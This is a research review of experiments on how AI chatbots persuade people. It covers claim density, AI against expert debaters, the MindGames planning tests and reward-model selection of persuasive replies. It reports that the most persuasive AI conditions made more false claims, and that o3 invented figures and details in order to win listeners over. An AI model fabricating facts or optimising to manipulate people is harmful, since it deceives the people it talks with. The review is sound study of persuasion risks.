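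These percentages are weak evidence. The study had 43 participants, with 14 each in the essay and chat groups, so 79% and 29% were eleven people and four. Alavi and colleagues asked participants whether their views had changed, and people who have just enjoyed a conversation may be more likely to say yes. They also did not equalise the time each group spent, and the chat could last up to 25 minutes.

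The differences between the trials look like this:

| Trial | AI model | Was the content equal? | Exposure | Outcome | Conversation compared with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | No, 200 words against a full conversation | About 1 minute of reading; 9 minutes of conversation on average | Agreement with political statements (0–100) | 2.94 and 3.60 points better |
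| Argyle and colleagues | GPT-4 | Similar main argument, amount not matched | Seconds to a few minutes; six turns in conversation | Attitudes to immigration or schools | No clear gain |
| Sehgal and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Unclear, formats standardised for length but the chatbot averaged 1,226 words | At least 3 minutes; conversation took 3 minutes longer | Intention to get screened (0–100) | About 1 point better for stool tests and 1 point worse for colonoscopies, neither significant |
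| Havin and Kleinman | GPT-4 | No, a paragraph per question against open-ended chat | No time limit on chat | Share of yes-or-no answers that changed | 19.2% against 18.4% |
| Walter | GPT-4o | Same list of arguments, but readers got ten and conversations covered about five | About 6 minutes of conversation | Distance from the middle of a seven-point scale | Fell by 0.14 against 0.24, not clearly different |
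| Alavi and colleagues | GPT-4.1 for the essays | Same five facts | Up to 25 minutes of chat, essay shorter | Self-reported change | Better for importance, equal for intentions |

Differences in content could explain part of this pattern. Conversation clearly beat a very short message and did slightly worse than a text with twice as many arguments. But content doesn't explain the smallest trial, where conversation did better on some measures with the facts held equal. The trials also differ in subject, sample size and outcome, and six trials are too few to separate these explanations.

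### The missing comparison

Only Alavi and colleagues gave readers and people in conversation the same facts, and they had just 14 people in each group. None of the larger trials compares a full persuasive conversation with a single message that has as many checkable claims, and it is unclear whether anyone has run such a large trial. Without one, the gain of 3 to 3.6 points in the largest trial is better seen as the combined effect of interaction, extra content and extra time.

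Researchers could create the missing single message for comparison from transcripts they already have. They could list every claim the model made to one participant, have the same model turn the list into a memo, and give it to someone with a similar starting opinion. If the memo changed readers' views as much as the conversations changed participants' views, the content would account for the persuasion. If it changed them less, the interaction might be adding something, or readers might have skimmed a long memo. The study would therefore also need to check how many of the claims people in each group took in.

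Conversation could be valuable even if answering objections adds nothing, because it could keep people from skimming. Participants in the largest trial stayed for nine minutes when they could have left much earlier, and it seems unlikely that many of them would have chosen to read a political memo for that long. Conversation might be the best way to get twenty pieces of evidence in front of a busy legislator, because each of her replies brings up a new reason to keep reading.

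All of these trials also used models from 2025 or earlier, and nearly all used a single short session. They can't rule out that a much more capable system would be far more persuasive in conversation than in writing. Such a system could ask better questions and notice evasive answers that GPT-4o would miss, though it could presumably also write a better memo.

On present evidence, it is doubtful that strong persuasion needs conversation, but probably true that conversation often helps somewhat. This does little to show that persuasion needs planning, because a persuader that responds to each message without planning ahead can also deliver more material and answer objections as they come up. The results would be evidence for planning only if the advantage of conversation depended on preparing for later turns, and none of these trials tested that.

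## What in a conversation does the persuading?

Conversation might persuade people because it lets the persuader adapt to the listener, or because it supplies more information. If most of the persuasion comes from adapting, planning can help, because a planner can ask questions to learn what to adapt to. But a system that knows a lot and writes quickly may gain little from planning if information is what mostly persuades people. Several teams have tried to separate these explanations by keeping the conversation and changing what the persuader does in it.

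Researchers usually measure information by *claim density*, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. For example, "Forty countries inspect aircraft engines every year" would count as a claim even if it were false, but "We all want our children to be safe" would not count.

### Eight ways to argue

The eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues compared in the largest trial were different instructions to the model. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. With the others, the model had to:

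- present plenty of facts and evidence
- draw out the listener's views at length before arguing, a method called *deep canvassing*
- tell stories
- show that other people, especially people like the listener, agree
- connect the position to moral values she already holds (*moral reframing*)
- argue in the manner of British parliamentary debates
- use any mixture of these methods, or none.

Models given the information instruction moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models given the basic instruction. The next best strategy beat the basic instruction by only 1.37 points. Deep canvassing and moral reframing did worse than the basic instruction.

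The result for deep canvassing matters most here. In the motivational interviews that Argyle and colleagues tested, the model could ask questions but couldn't introduce arguments. A model using deep canvassing asks questions first and then argues, like the planner in the example with two kinds of legislator, but it was still less persuasive than a model with no strategy.

This is evidence against always asking questions first, but a planner would ask only when it expected the answer to help more than another use of the turn. Conversations had only about seven turns, so a long opening round of questions must have left fewer for arguments. Some of the models in the trial were also very small and may have made little use of the answers they got.

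### Knowing the listener in advance

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested *personalisation*, which means giving the model information about the person it is trying to persuade. In the simplest version, the model received the participant's starting score and written explanation of their view. In the other versions, the team added details such as age, ideology and party, and used them to train either the model itself or a second model that picked the most promising reply from several candidates. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no version added more than 1 point in any experiment.

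This result should somewhat reassure the many people who worry that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to personal data. It is also evidence about planning. In the invented example, the planner used a turn to find out which worry the legislator had, and ended 2 points ahead. A participant's written explanation gives the persuader much the same information before the conversation starts. If such information added several points, and the models knew how to use it, personalisation should have helped more than it did.

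However, the models without this information could still adapt. A participant who worries about companies leaving will probably mention it in her first message, and any model can then respond to it. The experiment therefore found that knowing her reasons early adds little, but it didn't measure the effect of responding to them once she gives them, which could still be large.

### Counting claims

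Instructions that led models to make more claims also tended to be more persuasive. Across the eight instructions, the correlation between average claims and average persuasion was 0.76, but with so few instructions the 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information instruction and fewer than 10 with the others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the randomised differences in the trial (model, training, instruction and personalisation), and 75% among models with their developers' own training.

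Newer models may make more claims without any change in instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes 1,500 conversations in which a newer model was given a persuasion instruction from the original trial and argued 60 of the same issues. It made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in that trial. The change of model is the most obvious explanation, but nobody compared the old and new models directly.

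When the models made more claims, a larger share of those claims also tended to be false. A second AI system checked the claims in the largest trial against web sources and rated about 81% of them accurate. With the information instruction, the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62% for the March version of GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 82% to 72% in one experiment and from 70% to 56% in another. Hackenburg and colleagues also selected the 500 conversations whose combination of model, training and instruction they expected to be most persuasive. Those conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They contained 22 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

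Either false claims persuade better than true ones, or models that say more run out of true things to say. The trial offers some support for the second explanation. When the researchers told one large model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive. Its effect was 0.73 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. This is a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from comparing all the conditions, where the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict any extra persuasion once the team accounted for the total number of claims. An honest advocate for the bill would therefore lose little persuasiveness by using only true statistics, as long as there are enough of them.

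### AI against expert persuaders

If volume matters this much, an AI system should out-persuade people who are very good at reading an audience but are limited by how fast they can type. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments on ten UK policy questions. Listeners chatted by text with a person or an AI, without being told which. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

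The human persuaders included 132 ordinary participants, 87 winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, some of whom had competed in the world championships. In the second experiment, 43 elite debaters had a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The experts could prepare in advance, and the best could win bonuses of £1,000.

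The AI systems beat every group. Over the first two experiments, they moved listeners by an average of 13.9 points. They beat the elite debaters by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it, and the canvassers by 5.9 points. No individual human had an estimated effect larger than the AI average. These effects were measured straight after the conversation, and most had faded when the team contacted people again months later.

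In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. These are self-reports, and the persuaders chose their own methods, perhaps saving stories for difficult listeners. Still, if adapting to the listener were the main source of persuasion, we would expect experienced canvassers to do better than this.

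### Slowing the AI down

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half. The team tested how much this difference in *throughput* mattered by adding an AI whose replies had to be about as short and slow as a debater's.

Making it slow was easy, but language models don't reliably stick to a word limit. The team therefore changed the requested length every day. If Ē is the debaters' average message length, M̄ₜ is the model's average so far, and pₜ is the share of the planned conversations already finished, the request for the next day is

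ℓₜ = (Ē − pₜM̄ₜ) / (1 − pₜ).

Suppose the target is 51 words and the model has averaged 57 halfway through the experiment. The request then drops to (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5 = 45 words, which brings the final average back to 51 if the model complies.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |
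| Elite debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |

The restricted AI lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

The team then plotted average claims against average persuasion for 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation between the groups, and the pattern was about as strong among the human groups alone and among the AI groups alone. For a given number of claims, whether the persuader was human or AI made no clear difference. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75% of the variation. Listeners seemed to have little idea which claims were false, since the share of false claims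 in a conversation had almost no relationship with whether the listener thought her partner had made things up.

### How much does volume explain?

The throughput experiment is probably the best evidence that volume persuades, because the researchers randomly assigned listeners to the restricted or the unrestricted AI. But the restriction simultaneously changed the length of the replies, the time listeners waited for them, and the number of claims. A listener who waits 92 seconds for each reply may lose interest whatever the reply contains.

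Short replies also leave less room for adapting to the listener. If the legislator raises three objections in one message, a 294-word reply can answer all of them, while a 55-word reply can answer perhaps one. Listeners' ratings of their partner are consistent with some loss of adaptation. With the restricted AI, ratings of the partner's arguments and of how much the listener had learned fell by about 12 points, and ratings of how well the partner understood the listener fell by about 7. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the restriction mainly affected information, which seems right, but it may have reduced adaptation too.

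The comparison of 13 groups can't show whether making more claims causes more persuasion, because nobody randomised the number of claims. The groups also differ in how fluent and knowledgeable the persuaders were, and these qualities could produce both more claims and more persuasion. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, which suggests that length alone isn't the explanation.

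The researchers had also instructed the AI systems in these three experiments to persuade by providing information, because that had worked best in the earlier trial. So it is not very surprising that the systems' advantage depended on information. The experiments did not test an AI instructed to plan the conversation, which might have had a smaller advantage or gained it in a different way.

Volume explains the gap between AI and humans better than it explains the AI's whole effect. The unrestricted AI moved people by 13.9 points, and the restricted one still moved them by nearly 10, at a human pace and with a third of the claims. That remaining effect could come from the dozen claims it still made, from choosing them well, or from answering what the listener said.

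Each extra claim also seems to add less than the one before. At the 0.3 points per claim estimated in the earlier trial, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the AI's effect by 7.5 points, but the effect fell by only 4.2. On the logarithmic curve that the team used, going from 4 claims to 12 adds about as much as going from 12 to 37. If we take the difference between the two AI conditions at face value and extend the curve, doubling the unrestricted AI's effect would take roughly 1,500 claims in one conversation, which is more than anyone would read. This extrapolation from two points is crude, but it suggests that the number of claims can explain why today's AI systems beat debaters, and that adding more would not make them vastly more persuasive. A much stronger persuader would probably have to find better things to say.

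### Taking the facts away

Another way to test the role of information is to remove it, as *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) did in conversations where an AI argues against a conspiracy theory. In two experiments with 2,193 Americans, each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. They rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the AI responded.

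In the first experiment, GPT-4 with its normal instructions reduced confidence from 80.5 to 69.6, a fall of 10.9 points. When the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, confidence fell only 3.8 points. Some of that smaller fall may not be due to persuasion, because in the second experiment, people who talked with an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, also became 1.4 points less confident.

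Taking away other things made no detectable difference:

| Change to the conversation | Fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| AI informs instead of trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI keeps its replies as short as it can | 13.8 |
| AI may not use facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

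When GPT-4 tried only to inform, it made much less effort than usual to validate the participant and find common ground, yet it was as persuasive as before. Once the researchers accounted for the AI's other strategies, belief change across conversations was related to evidence and citations of sources, not to rapport. But each comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit from rapport.

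The AI without facts also told more stories, used more analogies and appealed more to feelings than the normal AI, so the experiment compares two styles of persuasion as well as the presence and absence of facts. A factual style may also work unusually well against conspiracy theories. If someone thinks the Moon landing was faked because the flag stood out without wind, the AI can point out that the flag had a rod along its top edge. The legislator's fear that companies will leave her state has no such simple answer. But facts probably help to persuade people on other topics too. Costello and colleagues cite experiments during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, in which Lin and colleagues found that AI canvassers became much less persuasive when they couldn't make factual claims.

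### Does listening help?

Canvassers and counsellors often say that people change their minds when they feel heard. *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in ten-minute video conversations about unauthorised immigration between trained professional canvassers and 1,485 Americans. The researchers separately randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser practised high-quality, nonjudgmental listening.

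The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the effects lasted at least five weeks. The listening made people think better of the canvasser and think more about the conversation, as the theory predicts, but the story worked just as well without the listening.

This result is stronger evidence against the adaptation account than a null result from a chatbot would be, because the listeners were skilled people on video and their listening visibly had an effect, though not on persuasion. It is also some evidence against a simple version of the volume account, because a single story contains few fact-checkable claims, yet it changed minds for weeks. Storytelling was less persuasive than information in the AI trials, but an AI has no life to tell stories about, and a human canvasser may be better at it.

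The experiment tested only whether feeling heard makes people more receptive. It didn't test whether canvassers persuade more people by using what they hear. For example, a canvasser who learns that the listener worries about wages could drop the planned story and talk about wages.

### Many facts or the right ones?

Costello and colleagues suggest that what matters in their conversations may be the right counter-evidence, not the amount. The main reason to think so is that when GPT-4 had to be brief, it wrote about half as many words and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2, yet people's confidence fell at least as much.

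At 0.3 points per claim, the missing claims should have made the brief AI 2.5 points less persuasive than the normal AI. That looks unlikely, because the 95% interval for the brief AI runs from 1.5 points worse than the normal AI to 6.9 points better. This is only mild evidence against the view that more claims are always better, because the 0.3 figure comes from political opinions, where each claim may matter more or less than it does for conspiracy theories, and because this is one comparison with 137 people in the brief condition.

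If the right facts matter, an AI that picks them is adapting to the listener, even if it seems only to recite information. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the AI worked from the reasons each participant had written down. In the second experiment, a single tailored message kept an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, so the AI may not need a conversation to use those reasons. But none of the conditions withheld the participant's reasons from the AI, so we don't know how much the tailoring contributed.

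Volume could even work because of matching. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more: each claim may add a little, many claims may make a case look strong regardless of their content, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that suits the listener. If the third reason is right, an AI that makes 37 claims is like the memo that gave ten arguments to a legislator who had one of ten worries. Both cover every possibility instead of finding out which one applies. That works on a paid participant who reads for 14 minutes, but probably less well on a legislator with two minutes to spare.

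Researchers could test this by showing each participant the claims that an AI had chosen for someone else with the same starting opinion. If those claims persuaded as well as claims chosen for the participant, choosing them individually would add very little. If they did much worse, adaptation would matter more than we would infer from the claim counts, but the AI could still be adapting reactively, by reading the legislator's last message and picking the fact that answers it. Planning ahead would help more only when the legislator wouldn't raise their real objection unless asked.

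## Do strong AI persuaders model the listener and plan?

MindGames is a persuasion game built around a listener who doesn't reveal what she knows or wants unless asked. Language models did much worse than people at the game when the listener was a bot, but at least as well when the listener was human.

The game tests a form of *theory of mind*, the ability to understand behaviour in terms of what someone believes and wants. Psychologists often test theory of mind with a story. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves it to a box, and a child has to predict where Sally will look. A language model could get this right just by learning that people look for things where they last saw them. *Planning theory of mind* is more demanding because it requires planning how to change someone's mind, using a causal model of what they know and want. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning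 Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindGames to test for it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) then tested a newer model and replaced the bot with people.

### A round of the game

A persuader and a listener discuss three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal may increase, decrease or not affect each of three things, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the listener to choose a particular proposal. The listener knows only five. She gives each proposal a point for every effect she likes, subtracts a point for every effect she dislikes, and prefers the proposal with the highest score.

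Suppose she likes safety, fast development and public trust, and the persuader wants her to choose proposal A. She doesn't know the four facts in italics. Those four follow an example in the 2026 paper, and the other five facts are invented to complete it.

| Proposal | Safety | Development speed | Public trust | Score at the start | Score after two facts | Score after all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
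| A | No effect | *Increases* | No effect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | No effect | *Increases* | *Increases* | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | *Decreases* | Increases | No effect | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The listener, a bot, starts out preferring proposal C. The persuader wins by revealing that A speeds up development and that C makes AI less safe. Revealing only one of these facts produces a tie, and the bot settles ties by keeping its initial preference. If the persuader reveals all four facts, the bot chooses B. The persuader can't take a fact back, so saying too much in the first message can lose the game. The researchers generated every round so that the persuader wins by revealing two particular facts and loses by revealing all of them.

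In the *revealed* condition, the persuader can see what the listener knows and values, so it can win with a single message. In the *hidden* condition it can see neither, and which facts it should reveal depends on both. If she disliked fast development, for instance, the news about A would count against A. The persuader therefore needs to ask what she knows and likes before it reveals anything. The bot answers such questions truthfully but volunteers nothing. As in the example with two kinds of legislator, asking helps only later.

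Guessing rarely works. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly with repeats, it needs to hit both winning facts and avoid both facts that make B attractive. The other five do no harm. Its chance of winning is

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts on every guess, and the second is the chance of picking both winning facts given that the harmful ones are avoided. The chance of winning is highest with six guesses, at 7.5%.

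### People ask, models tell

In the 2025 experiment, 124 people and several language models each played about 200 games per condition against the bot, with up to eight messages per game. People won 29% of the hidden games and 22% of the revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, a *reasoning model* that works through a problem at length before answering, won 78% of the revealed games but did not significantly beat chance in the hidden ones. The 2026 paper compares the same human results with OpenAI's later reasoning model o3, which won 65% of revealed games and 6% of hidden ones.

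The models mostly failed because they started arguing too soon. In its first message of a hidden game, o1-preview revealed about 2.3 facts, while people revealed 0.5. No people had won after one message, but 20% had won by the third and 29% by the eighth. The models won about as often with one message as with eight.

The newer o3 did ask questions, but it often told the bot too much. In hidden games, it on average asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts, compared with 6.1 questions and 2.5 facts for people. In one game that Moore and colleagues published, o3 opened by praising a proposal for speeding up AI development and raising public trust. It repeated this twice and didn't check whether the bot liked these effects until its fourth message. The bot disliked both. Later, o3 made up figures for the size of the effects, and the bot ignored them.

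The models may have been able to plan. In 2025, Moore and colleagues also gave o1-preview several easier versions of the hidden condition, with 20 games each. Hinting that it might want to ask about the listener's preferences didn't help. But it won 60% of games after seeing an example of a successful one, and 80% when it had to choose explicitly between asking and disclosing in each turn. So it could use the listener's answers, but usually didn't ask for them. Anyone who deploys such a model could change that with a better prompt.

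Winning a game in which the listener's knowledge and preferences are hidden wouldn't prove that a model plans either, since the model might open by asking about them out of habit.

People did slightly worse when the game showed them what the listener knew and wanted, though this should have helped if working that out was the hard part. A persuader has to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants struggled with the instructions. Some people won every game they played, and others won none. People seem to have known that they should ask but had trouble working out which facts to use, whereas the models could choose the facts but didn't ask.

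### When the listener is a person

The 2026 paper adds two experiments with human listeners, who didn't know whether they were talking with a person or o3. In the first, 152 participants acted as persuaders or listeners. The researchers told each listener which effects to like and dislike, and paid a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the second, with 79 participants, listeners judged proposals by their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. Here, a persuader could also win by changing what the listener cared about.

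Each pair of numbers below gives the hidden condition first and the revealed condition second:

| Listener | Persuader | Games | Success | Questions per game | Facts disclosed per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | o3 | About 200 each | 6%, 65% | 4.7, 3.3 | 5.3, 4.0 |
| Bot | People | 202, 199 | 29%, 22% | 6.1, 3.4 | 2.5, 2.4 |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 43, 35 | 51%, 66% | 0.4, 2.2 | 4.4, 3.7 |
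| People with assigned values | People | 44, 62 | 34%, 35% | 1.6, 1.4 | 1.9, 1.7 |
| People with their own values | o3 | 23, 18 | 43%, 94% | 0.6, 1.1 | 5.1, 4.9 |
| People with their own values | People | 57, 48 | 37%, 54% | 1.3, 1.3 | 2.6, 1.8 |

With human listeners, o3 almost stopped asking questions in the hidden condition, yet it won about half of the games with assigned values and 43% of the games with real values. Human persuaders also asked far fewer questions.

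Moore and colleagues also calculated what the bot would have chosen if it had heard the same facts as the human listeners. In the hidden games with assigned values, o3 won 51% of games against human listeners but would have won 2% against the bot. Human persuaders won 34% and would have won 2%. In the games with real values, across both conditions, o3 won 66% but would have won 12% against the bot, and human persuaders won 45% but would have won 4%.

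### Why would people move when the bot wouldn't?

Part of the gap arises because a person who sees two equally good proposals may go along with the persuader's favourite, while the bot never does. Going along needn't be a mistake. In the worked round, A is better for the listener than C, though B is better still. In the experiment with assigned values, people made the same choice as the bot 61% of the time and an equally good one 20% of the time. In the other 19%, they made a better choice, judged on all the facts. The bot almost never chose better than they did. So some of these successes come from reasonable cooperation rather than clever persuasion.

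People also volunteer what they care about, so persuaders have less need to ask. That alone can't explain the results, because if the persuaders had used this information to pick the two winning facts, their conversations would have convinced the bot too.

The persuaders could also say things that the bot ignores. In one conversation about ocean energy, o3 told a listener that the floating devices would leave the seabed undisturbed and that 2% of revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral. Neither detail is in the game, which specifies only whether each proposal raises or lowers three things. The listener asked several more questions, got similarly specific answers, and chose o3's proposal. In other conversations, o3 tried to change how much the listener valued something, for example by arguing that a wider choice of school lunches leads to longer queues and more waste.

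Moore and colleagues' data offer little support for their suggestion that o3 won people over by flooding them with information, although that would fit the results on claim density in political conversations. Once they accounted for the persuader and the condition, disclosing more facts was not clearly associated with more success, and with assigned values, longer messages were associated with less success. However, they counted only the game's nine facts as disclosures, so the claim about restoring kelp and coral wouldn't have counted.

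The comparison with the bot also depends on GPT-4o, which judged whether each message disclosed anything. In a check of 74 messages, it missed 8 of the 34 that a human rater thought contained a disclosure. Such errors would make the bot look harder to persuade than it should be, but they probably can't explain the gap between 2% and 51%.

### Do persuasion and planning come apart?

Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 links familiar situations with arguments that tend to work, while people can also reason about how beliefs and desires cause someone's choice. They acknowledge that their results can't establish this mechanism, and that o3's failures might come from weak multi-step planning in general or from a mismatch with such an unhelpful listener.

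The evidence that o3 persuades people better than people do is also weaker than it looks from the percentages. In the hidden condition with real values, o3's 43% is ten wins in 23 games. If we treat each game as independent, the data are compatible with o3 being anywhere from about 17 points worse than human persuaders to 30 points better, or from about 3 points worse to 38 points better with assigned values. Neither lead is statistically significant in the main analysis, though the leads in the revealed condition are.

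The researchers also excluded many games, mostly because the listener's first choice didn't match their assigned or estimated values. In the experiment with real values, they excluded 72% of o3's hidden games and 78% of its revealed ones. Listeners made their first choice before the conversation, so the persuader can't have caused the exclusions, but the remaining listeners may be unusual. When the researchers included the excluded games, o3's lead in the hidden condition with real values became significant. However, some of those listeners may have favoured the persuader's proposal from the start, so this analysis isn't conclusive either.

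It is also unclear how often persuaders would succeed by chance with human listeners, because the 7.5% baseline describes the bot. A person confused by the conversation who picked a proposal at random would choose the persuader's a third of the time, about as often as human persuaders won in the hidden condition. No group of listeners chose again without meeting a persuader, so we can't tell how many would have switched anyway.

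Even so, o3 probably persuaded people without the strategy needed to beat the bot. It asked about one question for every two hidden games, and its conversations would almost never have persuaded the bot. This counts against the claim that persuading people always requires that kind of planning.

When o3 could see everything about the bot, it found the winning facts in 65% of games. When it had the same information about people with assigned values, only 17% of its conversations would have won the bot over. This drop doesn't show that o3 can't plan, since it presumably could still pick the right facts. It may have tried other arguments because the listener talked like a person, or the listener may have agreed before o3 had revealed enough facts to win over the bot. Human persuaders show the same pattern. They won 29% of hidden games against the bot, but only 2% of their conversations with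 people would have won it over.

The experiment also doesn't rule out planning in conversations with people. MindGames tests for one plan, in which the persuader asks what the listener knows and wants, then reveals two facts. A persuader could plan differently, for example by saving its answer to an objection it expects later. In the published conversations, o3 mostly seems to react to what the listener says, though transcripts may not show whether a reply was planned.

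The result that most favours planning is that o3's win rate rose from 43% to 94% when it could see what listeners with real values knew and cared about. If that difference is real, a persuader that asked the right questions might win about twice as often as o3 did without this information. But the difference isn't significant once the excluded games are included, and the smaller rise with assigned values, from 51% to 66%, isn't significant either. The result also fits poorly with the political trial, where personal information added less than a point. Still, it makes o3's success without asking questions poor evidence that asking wouldn't help.

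How much planning helps may depend on how the listener thinks. The bot volunteers nothing, but unlike many experienced legislators, it answers every question honestly and never wonders what the persuader has left out. Moore and colleagues expect people to persuade listeners who think arguments through carefully better than o3 does. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

### Newer models

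o3 dates from April 2025 and much stronger models have appeared since, so its 6% may be a poor guide to what current systems can do. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, on a related task that involves no talking. The model has to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, to make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, it could let her see the machine there, send her out and then move it to another room.

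GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, although changes of setting affected its performance more than theirs. Most models did worse at creating false beliefs through actions than at answering questions about such beliefs, as we would expect if they were better at predicting beliefs than at planning how to change them. Slater and colleagues found no clear difference between the two kinds of task for GPT-5.

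This makes it less likely that language models in general can't plan around beliefs. But the task resembles MindGames' revealed condition, where o1-preview and o3 were already strong. The characters do only what the model directs, so it can infer their beliefs from what they have seen and never has to ask. GPT-5's success therefore doesn't show that it would ask questions when a listener's values are unknown. Developers can also try to build in the missing reasoning about the listener. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) describes a persuader that infers the listener's mental states step by step to choose a strategy.

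GPT-5's conversations with people also show when listeners change their minds. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), 84 people discussed with GPT-5 whether social media are making people stupid. They rated their agreement before the conversation and after each of GPT-5's four messages. About half ended only 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average, while the others ended 44 points closer. Those who moved more did so mostly early in the conversation, then drifted part of the way back.

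The early movement looks more like the effect of a good opening argument than of preparation for a stronger one later. If GPT-5 had been using its first messages to prepare, we would expect little movement at first and more towards the end. But the researchers set their analysis to divide people into two groups, so the split may be less sharp than it sounds, and asking for a rating after every message may have affected the answers. They also didn't compare GPT-5 with a persuader that asked questions first, so we can't tell from these curves whether a slower start would have led to a larger change by the end.

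## Does training or planning over whole conversations make a better persuader?

A persuader can behave like a planner without simulating future turns if training has taught it which replies tend to help later in the conversation. Some researchers have tried to build such persuaders by training them on the results of whole conversations. Others have made systems plan before each reply. If planning matters for persuasion, both kinds of system should persuade better than ones that only answer the latest message.

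The usual training method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earned more reward. In a conversation with the legislator, the *state* is everything she and the system have written so far, the *action* is the system's next reply, and the *reward* comes at the end, when she says whether she supports the bill.

It is hard to work out which reply led to the reward. Suppose the listener changes her mind after six turns. The relocation figures in turn five may have convinced her, but she may have brought up relocation only because of a question in turn two, and the reply in turn four may have annoyed her. The simplest method credits all six replies equally and relies on very many conversations to average out the mistakes. Conversations with people are slow and expensive, so most researchers train their systems with a *simulated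 listener*, a language model that plays the human side.

### A reward model tested on people

Hackenburg and colleagues used conversations with people instead of a simulated listener. They trained a *reward model*, a version of GPT-4o that predicts how persuasive a reply will be, on 56,283 conversations from their first experiment. In their later experiments, the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies in each turn, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

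Whether this counts as planning depends on what the reward model predicts. In their main text, Hackenburg and colleagues describe it as predicting belief change at each turn, which sounds reactive. Their supplement specifies that they cut each conversation into partial conversations (the first turn, the first two turns, and so on) and trained the model to predict from each one the overall persuasive impact at the end. They had no mid-conversation ratings to use, because participants rated their agreement only before and after the conversation.

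So the reward model estimates where the conversation will end up. In the planning persuader's notation, it scores a reply by the immediate change plus V(hₜ₊₁). Choosing the highest-scoring reply is a weak form of looking ahead, because the system can choose a question over an argument if similar questions tended to come before large changes of opinion.

It is weak because the value of a question depends on what the persuader does with the answer. The reward model was trained on conversations in which ordinary models chose the later replies, so it predicts how a conversation will end if the later replies are similar. In the invented example with two kinds of legislator, asking first and then using the matching argument gains 10 points, while arguing straight away gains 8. Suppose the models in the training conversations asked questions but followed up with the matching argument only 70% of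 the time. Asking would then have gained them 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.8 points on average, so the reward model would rate asking below arguing straight away, even for a persuader that always used the matching argument. Retraining the reward model on the improved persuader's own conversations could gradually correct this, but the team trained it only on the first experiment.

The gains were modest. The open models Llama 3.1 8B and 405B moved people by 7.3 points on average without the reward model and by 2.32 points more with it. The smaller model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models such as GPT-4.5 moved people by 9.8 points without the reward model, which added only 0.63 points. That gain averages the results of two experiments, one with no gain (−0.08 points) and one with a gain of 0.80.

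The team also trained the Llama models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, chosen after adjusting for each participant's starting view and background. This worked less well, adding 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. One possible reason is that a model that copies a successful conversation also copies the replies that didn't help persuade the participant.

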